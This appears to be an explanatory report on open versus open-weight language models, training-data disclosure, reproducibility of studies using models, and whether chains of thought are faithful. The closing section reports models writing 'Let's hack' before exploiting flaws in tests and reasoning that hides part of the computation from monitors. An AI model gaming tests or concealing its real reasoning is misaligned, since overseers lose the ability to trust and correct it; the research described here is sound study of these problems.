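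Neither body checks releases. Developers assign themselves a class under the framework, and others can dispute it. OSI reviews legal documents but not individual AI systems. OSI volunteers testing the definition found five models or families that passed (Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5), but OSI says this was not a certification.

Governments have since tried to standardise the vocabulary. On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 approved a non-binding scale with four labels. "Weights Available AI" has restrictions on its use, while "Open Weights AI" has the same parts under an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the data, except where sharing data is legally or technically impossible. "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires the data without exception. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped to draft the text, acknowledges that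 the text permits fewer reasons for withholding data than OSI's own definition. The scale does not cover checkpoints, evaluation code or most documentation, so it is easier to apply than the framework but less useful to a scientist.

### Two releases compared

The table below grades Kimi K3 and Olmo 3. Jasser assessed K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights, and the licence entry is what he expected at the time.

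| Component | Kimi K3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Published | Published, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights |
| Training code | Withheld | Published for the main training and for post-training |
| Training data | Withheld | Published for every stage |
| Filtering and processing code | Withheld with the rest of the training pipeline | Published, including the tool that removes duplicates |
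| Intermediate checkpoints | Withheld with the rest of the training pipeline | Published for every stage |
| Evaluation | Benchmark scores, many of them from Moonshot's own tests | Scores, the evaluation code and a tool for finding test questions in training data |
| Documentation | Nothing from which a reader could reconstruct the data | A long research paper and the training logs |
| Licence | A modified MIT licence with extra conditions | Apache 2.0 for the models, an open-data licence for the main training mix |

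Based on these entries, Olmo 3 belongs in Class I, meets OSI's definition and gets one of the top two G7 labels. K3 doesn't qualify even for Class III, because the framework excludes open licences to which a developer has added restrictions. K3 also fails OSI's definition, and its G7 label is "Weights Available" if the extra conditions restrict use.

K3 is by far the more capable model, with nearly ninety times as many weights as the larger Olmo 3 model. This gap is the main drawback of relying on fully open models for research. Researchers can learn a great deal about them, but a finding about a model with 32 billion weights may not hold for one with 2.8 trillion.

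Olmo 3 compares better with open-weight models of its own size. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 78.1% on the 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 70.9% for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 32B. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 57.5% against Qwen's 67.3%. Other fully open models vary widely. K2-V2, from the LLM360 project, scored 70.3% on the same AIME questions. Apertus, the model from the Swiss consortium mentioned earlier, scored 0.1%, but the version tested wasn't trained in extended reasoning, and its makers had put much of their effort into covering a very large number of languages. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, also counts Nvidia's Nemotron models as fully open, which suggests that a commercial company can afford to publish its data if it makes its money elsewhere.

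### Openwashing

Openwashing means advertising a model as open while withholding what would justify the word. The standard example is Llama, which Meta marketed as open source. According to the European Open Source AI Index, an academic project that rates models on many aspects of openness, Meta opened very little apart from the weights, "the most inscrutable component". The index has also criticised smaller European projects, including the privacy company Proton's assistant Lumo and the German OpenGPT-X.

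Some of it is probably confusion. A developer who releases weights under an Apache licence may believe that this makes the model open source, as it would for a program. White and colleagues also describe people who retrain a model released under a restrictive licence and publish the result under a permissive one, which they have no right to do.

Developers also benefit from the open-source label. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, warned that the EU's AI Act would make the label more valuable because it regulates open-source systems differently. Under the Act, a developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open licence is exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the architecture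 and use, but not the training data itself. Developers can therefore get the exemption for a release that falls well short of OSI's definition.

Mozilla audited sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data information that OSI requires. The sample consists of prominent releases, and the models that passed OSI's own trial show that better ones exist. Mozilla also slightly confuses the standard by printing the ten points of OSI's definition of open-source *software* beside the result. Those points cover matters such as redistribution and discrimination and don't mention training data. The data requirement comes from OSI's 2024 definition for AI. Still, the result agrees with other findings. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that five of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's figures carry an OSI-approved licence, and cautions that this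 doesn't mean they meet the AI definition.

According to OSI, about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, so a few omissions can affect many people. Anyone who builds on one of these models inherits its developer's undisclosed choices. The G7 text proposes a modest and sensible remedy, which is that anyone who calls an AI system open should at least state which components are available and with what restrictions.

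### What shared training data allows

The most common use of shared data is to check whether a model had seen the test. Suppose a model would answer a fraction *a* of fresh questions correctly, a fraction *c* of the test was in its training data, and it gets every leaked question right. It will then score

*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

A model that would otherwise score 60% on a test scores 68% if a fifth of the questions were in its training data and it remembers all their answers. Given the observed score *s* and the leaked share *c*, a researcher can estimate the score without leakage as *a* = (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). The estimate is rough because real models do not remember everything they have read. To measure *c*, a researcher searches the training text for short runs of words from each test question. This misses reworded questions, which can also inflate a score, as Arb Research and its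 partners found with Olmo 3. Finding those takes a more elaborate search, which also requires the training data.

Hidden data can also mislead researchers in subtler ways. Ettinger and colleagues point to experiments with post-training on checkable problems, in which rewards unrelated to correctness worked as well as rewards for right answers. They attribute this to contamination. If the test problems were already in a model's training data, almost any further training may bring out the answers. The leading work on this method used models with undisclosed training data, so researchers couldn't easily tell whether a model had improved or was reproducing memorized answers. Ai2 responded with Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which applies the method directly to the base model, using practice problems that Ai2 had checked against the earlier training text.

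Researchers can also look for the origin of particular statements. Ai2's OLMoTrace takes an answer from an Olmo model and finds stretches of it that appear word for word in the training data. It prioritises long and unusual stretches, because a phrase like "in the United States" would match millions of documents. The user can then read the documents that contain the matching text. If the model gives a wrong date for a battle, for example, the user may find the same wrong date on a web page in the training data.

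Matching a model's output to its training data is useful but limited. A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the model got its answer from there, since the same fact may appear on many other pages in different words. The absence of a match proves even less, because models paraphrase. When Ettinger and colleagues write that people can trace Olmo 3's reasoning back to its original training data, "trace" is best understood as "find similar text". To show that a document caused an answer, a researcher would have to remove the document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed, which is possible with a fully open model, though expensive.

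Other studies count words and phrases across the whole collection. Ai2 reports that scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, Northeastern University and the MD Anderson Cancer Center used infini-gram, its search engine for very large bodies of text, to study how Olmo 3 reasons about drug names. Such a search can show whether a model has trouble with a drug because its name is rare in the training text.

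### Why developers withhold the data

Copyright is the most serious legal obstacle. All Things Open points out that the EU's exceptions for text and data mining allow developers to train on a text but not to redistribute it. A European developer could therefore train a model lawfully but break the law by publishing the dataset. OSI adds that "public domain" means different things in different countries, so a developer may be confident of its own right to use a text but unable to assure users abroad of theirs.

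Disclosing training sources also carries a legal risk that secrecy reduces. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* discusses two public collections that contain questionable material, the Pile and Ai2's Dolma. The OSI sees reasons to believe that OpenAI, Anthropic and others trained on the same material, but this is much harder and more expensive to prove, so the complaints go to developers that disclose their sources. Secrecy doesn't guarantee protection, since Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors, but a published dataset makes a lawsuit much easier to prepare.

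Privacy and consent can rule out publication even where copyright does not. Web text contains names, addresses and medical information, and once a dataset has spread, nobody can delete a person's details from every copy on request. People may also have agreed to one use of their data but not others. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that provided them. Publishing those recordings would breach the communities' trust, even if it made the models easier to reproduce.

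Some training data is harmful in itself. In 2023, Stanford researchers found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators, and its publishers took it offline. The case shows the risk of publishing unchecked data, but it also supports disclosure, because the researchers could find the links only because the dataset was public. Closed developers' collections have had no such inspection. If a developer removes text about pathogens or hacking from its training data for safety, publishing the unfiltered data would give everyone a convenient collection of that text.

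Size is the weakest reason for withholding training data. At roughly four bytes per token, Olmo 3's 6 trillion tokens take up about 24 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Developers can publish a smaller file by listing web addresses instead of including the text, but pages change and disappear, so the list gradually stops matching the training data.

These reasons rarely apply to a whole dataset. A developer with some private records could still publish the rest of its data, and OSI and the G7 both expect it to. A company that withholds everything is more likely trying to keep its training methods from competitors or avoid lawsuits.

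### What the substitutes leave out

Developers who can't publish their data can describe it in a datasheet, or data card, which explains why someone made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. This helps a user who wants to know whether a model was trained on much Portuguese or any legal documents. It doesn't let anyone check whether the data includes a particular test question or person's blog. A datasheet also covers only the problems its author noticed, and the main reason to give outsiders the data is that they notice others.

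A developer can instead train only on text that it may freely share. The Common Pile, which EleutherAI and its partners released in 2025, contains 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Outsiders can inspect all of it, but some of the licences remain uncertain, because people upload material they have no rights to and label it as free. Such a collection is also skewed towards old books, government documents and computer code, with much less ordinary conversation. Studying it reveals little about the data used to train the models most people use.

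The EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The exemption for open-source models does not cover this duty. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. In it, developers name the main public datasets and state whether they licensed data from rightsholders, which of their own services supplied user data, and which models produced any synthetic data. They list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of text collected from them, though small companies can list fewer. They also describe how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to impose fines since August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

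California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and available to Californians, with exceptions for security, aviation and national defence. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The summary includes the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, whether it bought or licensed any of them, and whether they contain copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law also applies to companies that substantially retrain someone else's model. It does not require a list of domains, as the EU does, and sets no penalty of its own.

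The summaries give copyright holders a starting point. A newspaper can look for its domain in the European list, although a small website in the other 90% of domains will not appear even if the developer copied all of it. The summaries are of little use for science. Developers report the amount of text in bands on the template, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a model trained on a thousand times as much text as another can fall in the same band. Because the list names only domains, not individual pages, a researcher who reads that a developer took text from a large discussion forum cannot tell whether that text included the answers to a benchmark. Neither law requires a developer to measure the overlap between its training data and its tests, although it could do so and publish the result without revealing any of the text.

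### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best available measure of what companies disclose is an annual index from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scores thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use and effects. For instance, one indicator is whether the developer names its five largest sources of licensed data, and another is whether anyone outside the company has direct access to the training data.

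The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports on their own practices. They scored 13 companies, seven of which had submitted reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers collected public information by hand. An AI agent helped with the search, and people reviewed what it found. Companies could then respond to their scores.

The average company score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. Midjourney and xAI tied for last place with 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points since 2024, and Mistral's by 37.

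The fall in the average score overstates the decline in transparency. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them stricter. They also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs still ranked among the top three in 2025, but it no longer disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions, as it had in 2024.

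Companies that publish their models' weights do not necessarily disclose much else. On the Index, the five companies with open-weight flagship models scored higher on average than the eight without, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for most of the difference. Those two averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more widely used, averaged 30. All indicators in the Index count equally, so a company can get as much credit for publishing its organisation chart as for releasing its training code.

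Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Most companies published the results of many tests of their models, but Wan and colleagues found that none, not even IBM with its 95 points, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with those tests.

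## Repeating a result obtained with a language model

Attempts to repeat a study that uses a language model can fail for all the ordinary reasons and several new ones. The ordinary reasons already cause many failures. SCORE, an American-funded programme, published its main results on the social and behavioural sciences in April 2026. It offers a baseline because it examined papers from 2009 to 2018, before language models were common research tools.

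To test reproducibility, SCORE's researchers ran the original analysis on the original data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers and found that the original researchers had made them available for only 24%. Of the 143 papers they tested, about 54% reproduced exactly and about 74% reproduced at least approximately, which they define as within 15% of the original figures (or within 0.05 for p-values, the usual measure of statistical significance). According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 77% of papers reproduced exactly when the team had both data and code, but only 11% did when it had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

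Other SCORE teams did more than rerun the original analysis. For each of 100 papers, at least five analysts reanalysed the data in whatever way they thought best. Of these analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, but only 34% found an effect of nearly the same size. Teams also repeated 164 studies with new data. By the most common criterion, which requires a statistically significant result with the same pattern, 49% replicated. The new effects were typically less than half as large as the original ones. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried thirteen criteria and got replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, so the claim that half of studies replicate is true only under some definitions.

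### Attempts to repeat language-model studies

The most careful attempt so far comes from software engineering. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) collected 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, but on closer inspection only five did. The team reran each of the five up to 30 times, or until it had spent $500, and calculated the range containing the middle 95% of the new results. It counted any published figure outside that range as unlikely to be reproducible. The team mostly reproduced two of the five studies, but none fully, and did not reproduce the other three.

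The largest gap was in a study of translating programs from one programming language to another. The study reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, but fifteen new runs scored between 45.6% and 55.3%. The original paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so the team had to pick one, and nobody can now tell how much of the gap comes from that choice. In another study, a method for improving prompts had outperformed a simpler method in three programming languages. In the rerun, it did worse than the simpler method in two of them, which is more serious than a changed score because it reverses the paper's advice.

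Five studies are too few for a comparison with SCORE's 77%, and all five used one company's models. But most of the failures occurred before anyone ran a model. Of the 85 papers, 35 supplied no code or data, 15 supplied files too incomplete to repair, and eight did not name the model. Angermeir and colleagues found only one cause of failure specific to commercial models: the company had retired the model.

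### Making a study repeatable

Researchers can prevent many of these failures cheaply if they start before the first run. For the experiment on job applications and female names described earlier, the team would do the following:

1. *Fix the model.* For an open-weight model, record the exact revision and keep a copy. For a closed one, request a dated version such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The plain name "GPT-4o" may lead to a different version next month.
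2. *Record the route.* The same model can behave differently through a chat window, the developer's programming interface or a reseller. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, cite evidence that some resellers serve a different model from the one they advertise. Note the date, and whether memory, web search or other tools were on.
3. *Save the prompts and settings.* This means the full text, including any standing instructions, and every setting that affects how the software picks tokens.
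4. *Save every raw output*, labelled by application and run. If the company retires the model, these files are the only remaining evidence.
5. *Check the scores against people's.* Stoltz and colleagues advise testing the whole procedure on the task at hand, since a good score on a public benchmark doesn't show that the model can judge job applications.
6. *Run everything several times* and report the spread as well as the average.
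7. *Repeat the experiment on a second model*, preferably an open-weight one from another developer. If only one model marks women down, the finding is about that model.

A team that runs its own model should also record the hardware and software versions. It can package the software in a container, a file that recreates the setup on another machine.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

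Most variation between runs is deliberate, because the software picks tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours likely tokens. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.69 and 0.31. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

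Random sampling makes scores vary around a stable average from run to run, and some measures vary much more than others. When Angermeir and colleagues repeated a study on finding security flaws, one setup's accuracy stayed between 50% and 54% over 30 runs. Its precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, ranged from 50% to 82%, so a paper based on one run could have reported either extreme.

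Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation, because computers round. A computer that kept three significant digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it worked from left to right, since it would round 100.4 down each time. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. The chips that run language models add up long lists of numbers, and the order depends on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. Willison (2025) endorses an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that the variation comes mainly from the load on the server. A busy service groups more requests into each batch, so other users' requests can change the rounding in yours.

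The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" with "eggs" on one run and "butter" on another, even though the software chose the top-ranked token both times. Every later token then depends on different preceding text. The usual sign of this problem is two outputs that match word for word up to some point and then diverge.

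Models that write long chains of thought have many chances to diverge between runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics questions varied with a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points when the software used 16-bit numbers, and hardly at all with 32-bit numbers. There are only 30 questions, so 9 points is fewer than three questions, but developers often advertise smaller improvements.

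Anyone running an open-weight model can now remove most of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that gives identical results whatever the batch size but runs about 34% slower on average. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues against forcing models to be deterministic, and the objection has some merit. A reproducible output may still be an answer that the model would give only slightly more often than its opposite. Researchers who use deterministic software should therefore still vary the wording or the random seed to see whether the answer changes.

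### Updates and retirements

An update to a closed model looks different from random variation because the scores shift on some date and don't shift back. In the best-known case, from 2023, results on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* Many people concluded that the models had become worse at mathematics. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that all the numbers in the test were prime. GPT-4 had mostly switched from calling every number prime to calling every number composite. A test that included composite numbers would have revealed a change of habit rather than a loss of ability.

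Companies now offer dated versions of their language models. OpenAI says it won't change these versions in ways that affect their outputs, though Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has shown how well OpenAI keeps this promise. Researchers can check by sending the same few dozen prompts every week during a study and comparing the answers.

Companies still shut down dated versions of their models. Dong and colleagues used an open-weight model to list the models that researchers ran in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, published between 2018 and June 2026. In a manual check of 100 papers, 94.6% of the entries were correct. Nearly half of the papers published since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, as did 20,575 papers in the whole collection. By June 2026, the companies had marked for retirement at least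 one version used in 71.6% of these 20,575 papers, and had already shut down at least one used in 34.3%.

Many of these papers use several models, so the last figure doesn't mean that a third of them can't be repeated. In 1,348 papers, or about 7%, every closed model from the three companies had been retired. The true number is probably higher because Dong and colleagues could not match vague names such as "ChatGPT" to a retirement date. Only 14% of mentions gave an exact version.

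Some models are withdrawn before a paper about them can be published. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4.5 preview after less than five months, and Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet exactly a year after releasing it. As of July 2026, OpenAI was scheduled to retire the first version of GPT-5 on 11 December, sixteen months after its launch. Governments can also interrupt access, as the US government did with Anthropic's Fable model in 2026. Researchers who lose access to a model can no longer repeat results obtained with it, including tests of how well its written reasoning predicts its behaviour.

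Researchers also abandon models that are still available. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 models through the papers that cited them and defined a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stays above half its peak. Lifespans fell by 23% with each release year, so a model released three years after another would last less than half as long (0.77³ ≈ 0.46). The study excluded models whose use was still rising at the end of 2025, which probably exaggerates the decline, although the result held when Trišović required models to have a minimum age. Release year predicted lifespan better than openness did, but scientists can still return to an open-weight model after interest in it fades.

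### When a changed score means something

Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 test questions correctly, a score of 70%, and 66% after an update. If the questions are a random sample of the kind that interests the researchers, the score has a standard error, a typical distance from the true rate, of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 points. If the two scores come from separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 4.6 points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so the true change could be anything from a 13-point drop to a 5-point gain. A drop of 4 points is therefore weak evidence that the update did any harm. The researchers would need more than 1,000 questions for each version before 4 points amounted to two standard errors.

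They can do much better by giving both versions the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. A hard question is then hard for both versions, so the luck of drawing hard questions mostly cancels out. Only the questions on which the result changed affect the comparison. If *b* answers went from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the score fell by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of

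√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

If ten answers got worse and two got better, the score fell by 4 points, with a standard error of 1.7. An update that made no difference would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the drop is probably real. If 44 got worse and 36 got better, the score also fell by 4 points, but the standard error is 4.5 and the drop could easily be due to chance.

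An update that changes eighty of a model's answers might matter even if the average score barely moves. If the old version changes only five answers between two runs, the update has altered the model a great deal. Researchers can't see this by comparing the two average scores, which is a good reason to save the answer to each question.

Running the same 200 questions ten times averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the luck in choosing the questions, so it isn't a substitute for asking 2,000 different questions. A model that always gets the same 140 right will score 70% every time, but as an estimate of its accuracy on similar questions, that score still has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points.

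### Leakage

Leaked test material was inflating scientists' scores before they used language models. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed the problem in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), mostly in studies where scientists had trained their own, much smaller models. They found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. For example, researchers had put records of the same patient in both the training and the test data, or had given the model a variable that revealed the answer. By 2024 their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

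Those scientists could at least inspect their training data, but people who use somebody else's language model usually can't see what it was trained on. They may also cause the leak themselves. Michaelov and colleagues note that a company may train on its users' data, so if a team submits its test questions to a chatbot, the next version may be trained on them.

If test questions leaked into a model's training data, rerunning the study won't reveal it, because the model will still have an inflated score. Testing a second model may not reveal it either, because both developers probably collected the same web pages. Leakage tends to show when a model does far better on questions published before its training data ends than on later ones, or when its score falls after the questions are reworded or their numbers changed. The best protection is to write new questions and keep them offline until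 the test.

### Which claims need open weights

Michaelov and colleagues argue that the right choice of model depends on what the researchers want to conclude. The table adapts their scheme.

| Claim | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A system did this at least once | Yes | Yes |
| A system found a solution that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| This model performs at this level | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
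| This model does better than that one | Only if, in addition, the effect of the model can be separated from the rest of the product | Yes |
| The model's outputs reveal why it behaves this way | Only if, in addition, the company supplies information it now withholds | Yes |
| The network computes its answer this way | No | Sometimes, though the training data or code may also be necessary |

The company behind a closed product may add hidden instructions, a filter, a web search or a calculator to the language model, so a researcher who sees a good answer can't tell which part produced it. Companies also usually withhold the probabilities that the model assigned to different answers. Michaelov and colleagues describe a test in which Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. Researchers use these probabilities to test whether the model considers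 "leaves", which is unusual but possible, more likely than "water". Asking the model which is more sensible is a different test, because it also measures how well the model answers questions.

They conclude that closed models are unsuitable for most research *about* language models, with exceptions such as studies of how people are affected by the products they actually use. This seems right for general claims about language models, but many scientists use a model only as an instrument. If a historian has a closed model sort 10,000 letters by topic, checks a sample by hand and publishes all the labels, the finding is about the letters. Others can still check the labels once the model is no longer available, but they can't use it to sort new letters.

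Scientists are moving towards open-weight models, though perhaps not to make their results repeatable. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models in the research itself. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026, and the share using open-weight families reached 44.0%. The open-weight share may be slightly high because Dunivin classified whole families as open or closed, and Alibaba's mostly open Qwen family includes some closed models.

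Qwen alone accounted for half of this open-weight use, while the share of Meta's Llama fell. After adjusting for differences such as field and date, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of the 2026 papers with Chinese institutional affiliations used a Chinese open-weight model, against 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the estimates were 15.0% and 18.5%. If a general concern for open science had caused the shift, use of the Western open models should have grown too. Price, quality and familiarity seem more likely reasons. Whatever the motive, open weights make results easier to repeat, provided that the researchers say exactly which version they ran.

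### Repeating someone else's study

A team that wants to repeat a published study should change one thing at a time, so that a failure points to its cause.

1. *Recalculate the results from the saved outputs.* This needs no model. If the figures don't match, the fault lies in the analysis or the files.
2. *Run the original prompts on the original version*, several times. If the published figure falls well outside the new range, likely causes are an unreported setting, an update or a lucky first run.
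3. *If that version has gone, use its nearest successor*, and describe the work as a test of whether the finding carries over. A failure no longer shows that the original was wrong.
4. *Rerun the method that the study claims to beat.* Stoltz and colleagues cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve a class of equations faster than standard methods. In 60 of them, the researchers had understated how well the standard methods perform.
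5. *Write new test material and try another developer's model.* This is the only step that tests the general claim.

Angermeir and colleagues chose not to ask the original researchers for help because they wanted to know whether the published material was enough. A team that cares only about the finding should ask. Software may soon take over the first step. Weech (2026), in *Research-grade AI*, reports that several organisations, including the Institute for Replication, are building tools to check a paper's figures automatically from its code and data.

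### Reporting checklists

Several groups have turned this advice into checklists for researchers. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, introduced one as part of a reproducibility programme in 2019, and other conferences followed. In 2026, Feuerriegel and colleagues published GUIDE-LLM for behavioural scientists who use language models. Dong and colleagues compared the NeurIPS checklist and GUIDE-LLM with their own checklist, and the table gives part of their comparison.

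| Information | GUIDE-LLM | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and version | Yes | In part |
| Date of access | Yes | No |
| Prompts | Yes | In part |
| Settings such as temperature | Yes | In part |
| Number of runs and their spread | In part | Yes |
| Computing used | Optional | Yes |
| Planned retirement date | No | No |
| How to check the result after retirement | No | No |

GUIDE-LLM suits a study that sends prompts to a commercial model, while the NeurIPS form suits researchers who train and test their own models. Dong and colleagues add the last two items. To meet the final one, researchers can release the raw outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report its results, or state that nobody will be able to repeat the work exactly.

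There is some evidence that checklists change what researchers report. About three-quarters of the papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2019 came with code, up from about half the year before, though the conference had also begun to encourage code submission directly. Dong and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, who found that researchers in language processing reported more details, such as training settings, after their conferences adopted a checklist. Yet in the same field, only 14% of mentions of closed models give an exact version. In the life sciences, *Open and Sustainable AI* (Farrell, Adamidi and colleagues, 2025) reports that few researchers use many of the available checklists and that journals' requirements are loose or absent.

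It is less clear that better reporting makes results easier to repeat. Some of the papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined had a badge certifying that reviewers had found their code and data reusable, but about a year later half of these papers did not meet the badge's requirements. In SCORE, however, papers from journals that required data sharing reproduced more often, although such journals may also attract more careful researchers.

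Reviewers also need to know how to treat a blank answer. Michaelov and colleagues would let them reject a paper that doesn't justify its use of a closed model. Dong and colleagues want the items to be reporting requirements, not grounds for rejection, because they worry about researchers who can't afford the newest models or the hardware to run large ones. That is a good reason not to penalise the use of a cheap model, but it doesn't excuse leaving out the version number, since reporting it takes no money.

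## Testing whether a model's written reasoning is faithful

Rerunning a study shows whether a model gives the same answers again, but not why it gives them. The chain of thought is the obvious place to look for the reason, since it is in ordinary language. Researchers have several ways to test whether it gives the model's real reason, and the results vary widely between models and between tests.

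### Why the text can be informative

The best argument for reading a chain of thought comes from the structure of the network. A language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and results move only upwards. A result from a late layer can get back to the first layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it in again. So when a problem takes more consecutive steps than the stack allows, some intermediate result has to go into the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as using the text as working memory, and adds that people can usually understand the text because models learn to write from human language.

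The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, distinguished a model's need to write out its reasoning from a mere propensity to do so. Models often write out reasoning they don't need, and some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. This propensity is useful, but a change in training could remove it more easily than it could remove written reasoning that a model needs as working memory.

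Training also gives some reason to trust a model's written reasoning. When developers train a model by trial and error on checkable problems, they typically reward only the final answer, so training doesn't directly push the model to make its reasoning look good. The reasoning can therefore contain things that a developer would have penalised in an answer.

None of this guarantees that the text includes the reasoning an observer cares about. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model might write out harmless reasoning and do the rest inside the network, and that some dangerous actions may not take much reasoning.

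### The case that it is not an explanation

A chain of thought can read like an explanation without being one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four requirements for a faithful explanation:

- *Causal relevance.* Each step matters, so replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
- *Causal dependence.* The answer comes from the steps, not from some other factor that the steps merely justify.
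- *Completeness.* The text mentions every critical cause, though not every operation in the network.
- *Soundness.* The steps follow the rules of good reasoning, such as logic or law.

They call the four jointly necessary but also say soundness isn't a strict requirement. The second statement is better, because a model that reasons badly can still report its reasoning accurately.

A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful by leaving out some of the computation behind its answer. For example, a model works out the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 16, but then adds 13 to the other two and gets the correct answer, 30, so something outside the text corrected the mistake. Researchers who examined the inside of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly by looking up the rough size of such sums. When they asked how it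 had got the answer, it described carrying digits, as schoolchildren do. This explanation was a reply to a later question rather than a chain of thought, but it still left out much of what the model did.

Barez and colleagues think such failures are likely to persist because a network does many things in parallel and may reach one answer by several routes, while written reasoning describes one step after another and usually only one route. They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods. In 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, the main claims relied on the chain of thought as a true account of the model's computation.

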